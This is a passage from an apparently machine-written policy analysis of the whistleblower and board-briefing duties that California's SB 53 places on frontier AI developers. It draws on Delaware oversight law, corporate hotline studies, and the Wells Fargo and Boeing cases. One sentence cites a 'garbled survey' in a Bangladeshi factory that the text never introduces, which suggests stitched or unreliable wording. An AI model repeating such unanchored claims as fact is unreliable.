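| Outcome | Facts confirmed; repair due 31 July | Violation confirmed; test run; release delayed | Open; any report to the state due by 7 July |
| Disagreement | The safety team wants the model withdrawn until the repair | Reviewers disagree on whether a score of 47% is safe | None yet |
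| Updates to the reporter | Five sent, five due | Two sent, one due | None due |

If the first person to read a complaint about a model's behaviour classifies it as an ordinary engineering matter, the company may conclude that the act does not cover it and leave it out of the briefing. Directors should therefore get a line on every report the company excluded, with the name of the person who excluded it. The briefing should also give the age of each report separately, because the average of the three here, 76 days, would conceal that one has been open since January.

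LawAI regards the quarterly briefing as a check on both the reporting channel and the risks that employees raise. To check the channel, directors need the last row of the table, because a missed monthly update breaches the act and the reporter may be the only other person who knows about it.

If human resources checks for retaliation against an anonymous reporter by reviewing only the people who could have made the report, such as the 12 who saw a test result, it creates a list of suspects. It is safer to review every dismissal, transfer, pay cut and sudden drop in performance rating among all covered employees since the previous briefing, and to have someone outside their management line look for clusters. The directors then get the number of these changes and an explanation of any that look unusual.

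When no reports have arrived, the clause requires nothing. Directors should still receive the zero.

### How a report can wait 164 days

The company could lawfully have first told the directors about the January report in the table at that June meeting. If it briefed them on 16 January, the day before the report arrived, it had met its duty for the first quarter. The second quarter runs from 1 April to 30 June, so a briefing on 30 June, 164 days after the report, is still on time. By then the reporter should have had five monthly updates on the investigation, on the 17th of each month from February to June, but no outside director would have heard of it.

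The Legislature probably meant "once each quarter" to be looser than "every three months", because the act uses the latter phrase for the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A court might still read "once each quarter" as every three months, which would bring the deadline forward to 16 April. If it means once each calendar quarter, a report could wait up to 182 days, arriving on 2 July, the day after a briefing, and reaching directors on 31 December.

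A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, so an incident discovered on 17 January must be reported by 1 February. That is 149 days before the developer has to show its directors the employee report that revealed the incident.

A developer can close the gap with a rule. On the day a report arrives, the first person to read it identifies the earliest date after which the directors could no longer affect the result, such as a deadline for telling the state, a planned release, or the time when the reporter thinks the harm could occur. The directors must hear of the report before half the time until that date has passed, and no later than 30 days after the report arrives.

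- Where the 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life may apply, a director gets a telephone call within 12 hours.
- Where the 15-day limit may apply, the directors hear within seven days.
- The engineer's report came 42 days before a planned release, so the directors hear within 21 days, by 25 May.
- The January report had no obvious deadline, so they hear by 16 February, a day before the reporter's first update is due.

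Halving is arbitrary, but it gives the directors at least as long to act as management had to check the facts. The 30-day limit keeps an anonymous employee from learning the company's response before the board does. The weak point is that the first reader may misjudge the date or have a motive to misstate it. If an independent director receives every report on arrival, as recommended above for intake, somebody outside management can correct the date.

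The regular briefing should also come before the company sends its summary of internal-use risk to the state. An employee's report may contradict that summary, and the company could face a penalty for sending a misleading one.

### A report against the chief executive

If a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". This does not forbid showing the accused person the report, so a general counsel who forwards the report to an accused chief executive has not clearly broken the clause. But if that were the practice, the channel could hardly count as a reasonable process for anonymous reporting.

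The exception is also too wide if read literally. Once an employee has accused an officer or director of any wrongdoing, the company no longer has to share any report with that person. Management could stop briefing an awkward outside director after a single complaint. The sensible reading limits the exception to the report that makes the accusation and the messages that follow it, and a developer should write that limit into its policy.

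Suppose a report accuses the chief executive of ordering staff to drop a promised weapons test. The company need not brief the chief executive, but it must still brief the other officers, who all work for the chief executive. The act does not specify who runs the inquiry. If the compliance officer does, the chief executive can ask what the compliance team is working on, refuse the budget for an outside tester, or notice that someone has requested the messages about that test.

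When a report accuses the chief executive, an independent director should run the inquiry and hire outside lawyers and a technical reviewer whose bills do not go through management. Directors should discuss the report in a session without executives, and keep it out of the shared board papers, the circulated minutes and any calendar that the chief executive's assistant can open. The other officers should get the report only after the investigator has copied the evidence, which can still happen within the quarter. The chief executive must eventually hear the allegation to answer it, but can be told the substance without the reporter's wording.

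Close colleagues of an accused officer are harder to deal with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. If a report accused one of them, the company would still have to brief the other. The board can solve this by extending its own rule to relatives and to anyone who took part in the decision at issue.

Under SB 53, a report that names nobody still goes to the executive responsible for what it describes. SB 1047 would have handled this better, because it would have given reports only to officers and directors "whose acts or omissions are not implicated", a test that depends on what happened and not on whether the reporter accused somebody. If a report alleges that the whole board knowingly approved an illegal release, SB 53 no longer requires the company to brief any director. The company should have an outside lawyer ready to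 receive such a report, and should remind the reporter that the California Attorney General will take it.

### Why Delaware directors might act on a briefing

SB 53 has no penalty for a director who reads a report and does nothing. The main legal pressure on directors comes from the corporate law of the state where the company is incorporated, most often Delaware. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that under Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine, named for a 1996 ruling, directors can be liable if, in bad faith, they fail to set up a reasonable system for bringing them information, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings.

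A stockholder brings the claim in a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the stockholder must usually show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

Courts dismissed nearly all claims that directors had failed to oversee their companies until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, the central risk of the business. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, let a similar case proceed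 over the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, no regular safety reports and no channel of its own for employees' safety complaints.

The McDonald's ruling of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Stockholders alleged that the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the court refused to dismiss the claim against him, according to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*. The court reasoned in part that a board depends on officers to pass information up. So a head of safety who receives a grave report in January and holds it until June might be exposed to liability even though the directors lawfully knew nothing. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's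 directors (Goodwin, 2023), who had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

A developer that briefs its directors as SB 53 requires will rarely be accused of having no reporting system, but the briefings make it easier to show that directors ignored a warning, because they must cover every report. In a 2025 case about Regions Financial, a bank, the court had to infer that the board knew of a former lawyer's complaint that the bank's overdraft fees were illegal. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga note in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that courts have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, since it doesn't prove wrongdoing. The Regions complaint counted as one partly because the lawyer's job had included identifying legal risks. Covered employees are by definition responsible for safety risks, so a detailed report from one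 should carry similar weight, though a court may be less sure of an anonymous author's expertise.

The Regions board had discussed the complaint and hired a law firm to review the fees, but the bank kept charging them for about 20 months. The stockholder alleged that the board was keeping the fees while it looked for income to replace them, and the court found this plausible enough to let the claim against the directors proceed. The bank had paid $191 million to settle with a federal regulator. An AI developer that confirmed a breach of its framework and put off the missing test until after a profitable launch would be in a similar position.

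Delaware courts are much harder on directors who let a company break the law than on those who take a business risk that turns out badly. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that skips a promised safety test now violates California law. Directors who receive a report of a skipped test have therefore been warned of illegality, even if they doubt that the model is dangerous.

### Whether a fuller briefing increases the risk

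Company lawyers may conclude that directors are safer the less they see. Sarah Abrams, who heads claims at a liability insurer, warned after SB 53 passed that a paper trail of internal complaints could contribute to *Caremark* suits.

A second Boeing decision, issued on 13 August 2026, weakens that argument. After a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, stockholders claimed that the board had ignored warnings in its own safety reports, and their complaint spent 95 pages on those reports. Judge Morgan Zurn, who had let the 2021 case proceed, dismissed this one. Under her ruling, a report is a red flag only if it reaches the directors, clearly signals illegality or impending disaster, is consciously ignored and is closely connected to the harm that follows, and thorough reporting is not evidence of bad faith. Debevoise notes that Boeing's records helped because they showed how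 each problem was diagnosed, who was responsible for it and what the response was.

The cover sheet above should therefore name an owner for every repair, and the minutes should record what the directors decided and why. Repeated reports marked "under review" would not protect the directors. In January 2026 the court let claims proceed against directors of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, over allegations of sexual misconduct. It held that a response is not enough if it is plausibly "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging" and accompanied by concealment, according to Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*.

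### The limits of the pressure

Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) reports that stockholders still need "fairly extreme facts" to get past a motion to dismiss. The first *Caremark* trial, over Blue Bell, ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) then predicted that the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had troubled the court.

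The claim also arises only after the company has suffered serious damage. If directors ignore the engineer's report and the released model hurts nobody, there is nothing to recover. This makes the claim poorly suited to risks that are unlikely in any given year but enormous when they occur. Evidence is also harder to get because Delaware narrowed stockholders' access to company records in 2025, a change Weinstein and colleagues expect to discourage suits. The main evidence left is formal board papers, most of which management writes.

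Other states protect directors more. Texas passed a law in 2025 to shield them from what the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) calls "frivolous suits". Listed companies there can require a stockholder to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, or $30 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

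Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. These directors owe the same duty of loyalty as directors of other corporations, so *Caremark* applies to them. Because of the balancing duty, a board that wants to act on a report can delay a lucrative release for safety's sake with less fear of a suit over lost profits.

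The public benefit provisions do little to make a reluctant board act. A board's decision about how to balance competing interests stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board could read a report about a dangerous model, weigh the danger against the model's benefits and release it, provided the release broke no law. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. People a model might injure have no claim against the directors under these provisions.

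## What studies of corporate hotlines have found

SB 53 is less than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a study of the channels it requires. The closest evidence comes from the hotlines that American companies have run since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mostly for complaints about money and colleagues. Directors can act on a quarterly briefing only if employees find the channel, use it and have their reports taken seriously. Researchers have studied each of these steps at ordinary companies.

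### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and, to remove weak claims, dropped cases against companies with under $750 million in assets, cases that courts had dismissed and cases that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light.

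Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. Industry regulators and journalists each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. This is partly because employees come across fraud in their ordinary work, while securities regulators and lawyers have to look for it.

Employees often suffered for speaking up. They did not identify themselves individually in 45% of the cases they exposed. When they did, 82% of the cases included an allegation that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Money seems to have made a difference. People who report fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for employees had any effect, although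 their cases end only two years after that law passed. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 protects employees but offers no reward.

The study covers only frauds that became public, so its 216 cases leave out any fraud that a manager stopped quietly after an employee reported it. It may also undercount employees who exposed fraud, because a journalist credited with a story may have had a secret source inside the company. The study credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not to Sherron Watkins, who had warned the chief executive.

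*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, draws on members' accounts of 2,402 frauds they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of all detections. Many tipsters did not use a hotline. Among those who went to a person instead of using a formal channel, the largest group, 32%, told their direct supervisor.

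Organisations with a formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to discover it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. ACFE made the same comparison for 18 anti-fraud controls, from codes of conduct to surprise audits, and all 18 were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. Well-run organisations tend to have most of these controls at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the reporting channel, or any other single control, contributes. The survey also covers only discovered frauds, and ACFE members chose which cases to submit.

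### Testing hotlines by using them

A company can list a hotline in its code of conduct without anyone checking that it works. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tried the hotlines of 250 companies and sent them questions about possible misconduct. The companies were a random sample of large and mid-sized firms on US stock exchanges.

An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the design in detail. The university's lawyers worried about liability for false reports, so each message asked for advice about something that might turn out to be misconduct. Soltes wrote four:

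- A city council member, who could influence zoning decisions affecting the company, wanted to use its car park for his child's school.
- Someone was holding back invoices.
- A photograph showed a colleague with a swastika sign at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gave a client's account to staff who drank with the client, and the writer did not drink for religious reasons.

Soltes sent the questions in random order over two months in 2017. He used web forms or email so that every company received the same wording.

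Of the 250 companies, 49 had at least one obstacle to reporting, with 53 obstacles in all. Soltes could not test another 19 companies, some of which kept the contact details behind a staff login.

| Route | Obstacles | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 43 | 20 links led to the vendor's general page and not to the company's form; 13 sites were incomplete or did not work; 6 returned errors; 4 had other faults |
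| Email | 5 | 4 addresses bounced; 1 accepted messages only from company accounts |
| Telephone | 5 | 2 lines were disconnected; 1 number was wrong; 1 person who answered did not know it was the hotline; 1 line worked only some of the time |

A few of these faults would have exposed the reporter. The company that accepted email only from its own accounts still called its hotline anonymous. At another, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.

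Soltes found that companies with stronger financial controls were, if anything, more likely to have an obstacle to using their hotlines. The most likely explanation is neglect. A company sets up a working hotline, then changes its vendor or web address, and nobody checks that the old link still works.

Companies answered most questions that got through. They left 64 of 638 questions (10%) unanswered after two weeks or closed them without a reply. Replies took under five days on average, and companies handled questions about harassment and discrimination roughly as well as those about money. Soltes concluded that claims of companies routinely ignoring their hotlines are overstated.

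The replies differed in substance, though. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between allowing it and forbidding it. Some companies described the invoices as possible financial fraud, and others saw ordinary cash management. Two passed the invoice question to human resources. Companies treated the invoices as serious in 18% of replies signed by a named person and 4% of unsigned replies, perhaps because the signed replies came from someone who had read the question more carefully.

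The test doesn't show what the companies finally decided, because Soltes never answered follow-up questions. Replying promptly also takes much less work than investigating. Smaller firms, which Soltes left out, probably do worse.

### How often people report and how often they are right

Most of the base rates come from NAVEX, the vendor whose platform Anthropic uses. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 client organisations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025. At the median organisation:

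- there were 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record;
- 55% of reports were anonymous;
- investigators substantiated 44% of the allegations on which they reached a finding;
- a case took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before.

Safecall (2026), a rival hotline provider, reports that 56% of its cases are anonymous, so the evidence on anonymity, at least, does not come from only one vendor's clients.

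The data come from customers of NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and describes high use of them as a sign of trust. NAVEX leaves out any organisation that received fewer than 10 reports in the year, so a company whose hotline nobody uses doesn't appear. A company with 300 employees appears only if it had at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the median. Rates vary widely even among the organisations included, with the middle half receiving between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees.

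A developer with 4,000 staff and a channel open to all of them could expect about 66 reports a year at the median rate. Very few would resemble the warnings SB 53 is meant to elicit, because nearly half of all reports in NAVEX's data concern conduct between colleagues. The closest category, product quality and safety, made up 0.69% of reports. At that rate, the developer would receive one such report about every two years. An AI developer employs far more people to look for dangers than a retailer or a hospital does, so its rate could be much higher, but a quarter without such a report is weak evidence either way.

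Substantiation rates vary enormously by subject. The table pools all reports of each kind from 2025.

| Subject of the report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 5.30% | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 18% | 69% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.60% | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.28% | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.62% | 41% | 45% |
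| Discrimination | 5.59% | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 31% | 16% |

The subjects at the top mostly leave a physical or electronic trace, such as a faulty part or a file sent to the wrong person. Discrimination and retaliation depend on why a manager did something, which is much harder to prove. The 16% rate for retaliation may mean that most complaints are unfounded or that companies are poor at investigating themselves, and the data cannot separate the two. Either way, companies confirm few allegations of retaliation, which matters to an employee deciding whether to use a channel. The rate for accounting, the subject for which Congress required hotlines, fell from 61% to 46% in a single year, so small annual changes may mean little.

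NAVEX found that at the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters ever logged back in to their case. If AI researchers behave similarly, most of SB 53's monthly updates to anonymous reporters would go unread, although people may return more often when they are legally entitled to updates. The median closing time in NAVEX's data was 28 days, so an ordinary complaint is often closed before the first update is due. A dispute about a model's capabilities will usually last longer, so the updates matter more for technical reports than for most of what hotlines handle.

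### Whether recipients discount anonymous reports

In an experiment published in 2011, James Hunton and Jacob Rose presented audit committee members with an allegation. They reported that the directors found it less credible, and would devote fewer resources to investigating it, when it came from an anonymous source. Researchers still cite the result, but it is unsafe to rely on. Bentley University, where Hunton had taught, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data for two other papers, neither written with Rose, and journals have since retracted many of his articles.

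Company records are consistent with the finding but don't establish it. In NAVEX's data, the median organisation substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Investigators may try less hard when a report is anonymous, or they may have less to work with, since most anonymous reporters never return to answer a question. The subjects of the reports matter too, because people are more likely to withhold their names in disputes with colleagues, where claims are hard to prove.

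Anonymity alone cannot explain the differences in how often companies substantiate reports. Web reports are anonymous more often than telephone reports (71% against 50%), yet companies substantiate a larger share of them (39% against 33%). A web form gives people time to set out what they know.

The gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports is probably wider than NAVEX's figures show. NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for insufficient information, which seems to happen more often with anonymous reports. If a company closed 100 anonymous reports, could not decide 30 of them and confirmed 24 of the other 70, its substantiation rate would be 34%, although it had confirmed only 24% of all the reports. A company that wants to know how its anonymous reporters fare should count the undecided cases separately.

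Even so, a rate of 34% means that investigators confirmed about one in three of the anonymous reports on which they reached a finding, which is a strong reason to investigate them all. Kyle Welch, an accounting professor at George Washington University, writes in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that his research with Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah found secondhand reports more credible than people had thought.

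In the 2018 draft, Soltes classed 33 of the 250 companies (13%) as discouraging anonymity in their codes of conduct, for example by warning that an investigation might be impossible without a name. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years, and those with signs of weak financial controls, were more likely to discourage it. These companies may only have wanted reports that were easier to investigate, but such language discourages frightened employees from reporting at the companies where reports are most needed.

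### Whether an anonymous route replaces open reporting

An anonymous channel could also do harm if people who would have spoken openly use it instead. In Steven Kaplan and Joseph Schultz's *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (2007), participants read about wrongdoing at a company and rated how likely they would be to report it through different routes. Those offered an anonymous channel said they were less likely to use routes that would identify them.

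If an anonymous channel drew people away from raising concerns in person, a developer would hear fewer objections in research meetings, where colleagues can answer them, and receive more through a web form that a compliance officer reads. In NAVEX's data, companies substantiated 60% of the reports that arrived by routes other than a hotline or web form. Most of those reports were made in person, and only 3% were anonymous. The shift might therefore turn some strong reports into weaker ones.

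But Kaplan and Schultz measured what people said they would do, while *Influences on Students' Decisions to Report Cheating* measured what students in a laboratory did when they could report cheating. Anonymity made no significant difference to whether students reported. They reported more when their reward depended on the group's test scores than when it depended on their own. A student who reports cheating in an experiment risks much less than an employee who reports a manager, so the experiment may understate the value of anonymity. The result on rewards is more troubling for AI developers, because a researcher who owns shares may lose money if a report delays a launch.

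Employees still report concerns openly after two decades of hotlines. Organisations that record concerns from every source, including conversations with managers, received a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees in 2025, compared with 1.06 at those that count only the hotline and web form. These figures do not show how many people would have spoken openly without a hotline, but they do not suggest that anonymous channels have replaced open reporting. A developer should record safety concerns from both routes, or it will mistake a shift between them for a change in the number of problems.

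### What a high number of reports means

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines whether a high number of reports reflects many problems at a company or employees who expect a report to do some good. NAVEX gave Stubben and Welch access to nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data included the type of report, how often managers opened it and how the case ended, but not the reporter's own words. The study compared the volume of reports with later government fines and significant lawsuits, using statistical controls for differences between companies.

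*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) found that companies with more internal reports had fewer fines and lawsuits and paid less for them. The paper interprets a high volume of reports as a sign that management is trying to address problems early. A manager who hears early about harassment or a falsified record can deal with it before it gets worse or someone takes it to a lawyer.

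Regional figures support the idea that the number of reports depends at least as much on willingness to report as on the amount of wrongdoing. According to NAVEX (2025), European organisations went from 0.49 reports per 100 employees in 2023 to 0.67 in 2024. Misconduct in Europe is very unlikely to have risen by more than a third in a year. Organisations based in North America received more than twice as many reports as European ones, and this gap is also more likely to reflect differences in custom and publicity than in behaviour.

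Managers often do not want reports. An article on the study by NAVEX Global (2018) describes executive teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports, which a company can achieve by not telling anyone about the hotline. It also cites a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

The correlation between greater use of reporting systems and fewer lawsuits does not show that encouraging reports prevents them. Good managers may both welcome complaints and give people less reason to sue. According to the NAVEX Global article, the companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and both traits could help a company avoid lawsuits. Statistical controls can account for differences the researchers measured, but not for differences in managers' character.

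Fines and lawsuits also measure a company's legal trouble rather than harm to other people. A company that learns of a problem early can fix it or quietly settle with the few people who know, and either would reduce its lawsuits. The difference may not matter much to a listed company's shareholders, but an SB 53 channel exists to protect the public, so a low number of lawsuits would be poor evidence that it works.

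Whether a reporting channel helps may depend on what happens after a report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the organisation punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly, a condition the researchers chose because they regard it as usual in practice. They concluded that a reporting system may backfire when sanctions are this weak. NAVEX's latest figures are mixed. Companies were less likely than at any time in five years to take no action on a substantiated report, but they used training and formal discipline more often, and dismissal less often in several major categories, including accounting.

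### From fraud to disputed technical risk

These studies consistently found that employees are an important source of warnings, that many of them prefer to stay anonymous, and that what a company does with a report varies far more than its written policy suggests. None of the studies of real hotlines randomly assigned hotlines to some companies and not others, so none can show how much misconduct a hotline prevents. The randomized experiments mostly used students. The garbled survey in the Bangladeshi factory surveyed workers, but it tested a way of asking questions, not a standing channel.

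Soltes's findings about access carry over to AI developers with little adjustment, since a dead link blocks any report, whether it concerns a pathogen or an invoice. The finding that employees come across problems in their ordinary work also carries over, and it probably applies more strongly to AI. Auditors, industry regulators and journalists together exposed 36% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, but few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI developer before it releases a model.

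The evidence on outcomes transfers less well to AI developers because the company itself may gain from the misconduct. In 90% of ACFE's cases somebody stole or misused the employer's assets, so the employer was the victim and had reason to welcome a tip. The frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study mostly concern what companies told investors, and the managers who would have received an internal warning were often responsible for the fraud. A team that skips a safety test to meet a launch date is closer to the investor frauds, since the company stands to profit from the shortcut. The smaller losses at organisations with hotlines are therefore weak evidence that a developer will act on a report when doing so means giving up a launch.

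The substantiation rates carry over only to the factual half of the engineer's report, that a test was skipped. This resembles a complaint about product quality, which companies substantiate 69% of the time. The other half, that the model is dangerous, is closer to Soltes's question about the car park. Companies gave opposite answers to that question even though they had the same facts and long-established rules on bribery, and safety teams have far less settled rules to apply.

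Most frauds do their damage gradually, so a company that discovers one after 11 months instead of 17 prevents some of the loss. But a dangerous model may do most of its harm in one event, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. For a report made weeks before a launch, the important measure is how many days pass before someone who can delay the launch reads it, which none of the hotline studies recorded.

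## Cases of internal reports that were acted on or ignored

Investigators have traced what happened to individual warnings between the employees who sent them and the people who could act on them, in detail at a bank and in less detail at an aircraft maker and a nuclear power station. There is less evidence from AI companies, and much of it rests on accounts that the companies dispute.

### Wells Fargo's ethics line

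In September 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, settled with regulators over as many as two million accounts that employees had opened without customers' consent. Its independent directors then hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The board's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed a sales system that pressured branch staff so heavily that many feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals.

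Wells Fargo employees had been reporting sales cheating for years, including through the bank's hotline, the EthicsLine. Investigators independent of the branches looked into the allegations, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. But it treated each case as one employee's misconduct and left the sales goals in place.

In August 2004 one manager on the investigations team asked about the cause. The manager wrote that staff felt they could not meet their goals without "gaming the system", and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The report went to the chief auditor, human resources staff and an employment lawyer, but the directors' lawyers found no evidence that it went any higher. Four months later, a memo to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, did not mention its content.

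The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, later examined its own failure to act at Wells Fargo. According to its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), reports to the bank's board had shown since 2005 that sales violations were the largest category of EthicsLine cases. The figures arrived in quarterly packs of 50 to 150 pages, mixed in with cases of embezzlement and expense fraud, and management did not list sales practices as a noteworthy risk until 2014. In May 2015 a board committee asked for the total number of dismissals across the branches. Managers reported about 230 dismissals but left out the total, which was far higher. The directors learned the full number from the 2016 settlements.

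In January 2010 OCC examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning the incentive plans. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. This was a bad answer because all 700 complaints concerned the same thing, although Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports generally face fewer lawsuits. The examiners did not ask for an analysis, and another OCC examination that year assessed the whistleblower process without looking into what most of the cases were about. The bank's auditors made a similar mistake in December 2013, when they rated its handling of sales violations "Effective" because it was finding cases, investigating them and firing people.

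Some people who reported misconduct lost their jobs. In April 2017 OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints, ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a Los Angeles manager and pay him about $5.4 million (OSHA, 2017). He had told his superiors and the ethics line that two bankers he supervised appeared to be committing fraud, and he had not found work in banking since the bank dismissed him in 2010. The bank denied the claim, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The case was unrelated to the fake accounts, according to Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Ordered To Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4M In Lost Wages* (2017).

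In July, OSHA (2017) issued a second order, which did concern accounts opened without consent. A branch manager in Pomona had reported bankers under her for opening them, and Wells Fargo fired her in September 2011. OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500. Wells Fargo disagreed and said it would ask for a full hearing, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

Former Wells Fargo employees told reporters similar stories. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, called the ethics line about instructions to open phony accounts and emailed human resources in September 2013. The bank dismissed him for lateness eight days after the email, according to CNNMoney's *Wells Fargo Admits to Signs of Worker Retaliation*.

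It is unclear how many cases of retaliation there were at Wells Fargo. The bank's outside lawyers reviewed the files of 885 employees and found eight that raised concerns. The directors' own lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation when their report came out, but their review was unfinished. The bank's review covered ethics line callers whom it disciplined or dismissed within a year, and former employees who had alleged retaliation in the press. It included only callers who had given their names, about 40% of the total. If a manager guessed who had made an anonymous call and punished that person, the review would have missed it. Wells Fargo later introduced outside legal review of certain retaliation claims (American Banker's *Wells Fargo bends to critics in its latest response to scandals*).

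The Los Angeles Times exposed Wells Fargo's sales practices in late 2013, the city's attorney sued in May 2015, and the bank announced the end of its sales goals only after the settlements. Its EthicsLine had working phones and independent investigators, but nobody had the job of grouping cases by cause and reporting the pattern to someone with power over the goals. An AI developer could repeat this on a much smaller scale. If three teams skip a safety test before three different launches, the company can confirm each report and reprimand each team without checking whether the launch schedule was the common cause.

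### Boeing's Speak Up portal

Boeing opened an online reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Employees can use it to confidentially report concerns about product safety, production quality or ethics. Boeing also promoted the portal to the employees it pays to certify its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as a way to report pressure from colleagues who want an approval.

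Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, and the expert panel reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* records that employees, including some who certify aircraft, questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had moved the certifying staff away from the managers whose work they check, which helped protect them, but the panel thought they could still be punished through decisions on salaries and the order of furloughs.

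The panel also found that employees hesitated to report because their managers had conflicts of interest, and that confusion about the safety programmes might discourage reporting, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Boeing had been running a campaign with the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel observed plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. Among other things, the panel recommended creating autonomous safety reporting channels, Aerospace Testing International reported.

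Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular incidents, so its evidence is mainly about whether employees trusted the system. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Even so, employees' distrust of a channel that had been open for more than four years is a serious finding.

The FAA's September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. That spring, Boeing had said that Speak Up reports were up more than 500% on 2023, which it took as a sign of a healthier reporting culture. The door plug accident probably contributed to the increase too. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee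 had pressed a certifying staff member to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

### A skipped test that Boeing did correct

In spring 2024 a Boeing employee noticed something irregular about a required test at the point where the 787's wings join the body. He told his manager, who took it to senior executives. Boeing found that several people had recorded the test as complete without doing it, and informed the FAA in April. The FAA opened an investigation, and Boeing began reinspecting the 787s still in production. Its engineers concluded that aircraft in service were in no immediate danger, and the head of the 787 programme thanked the employee in a message to staff.

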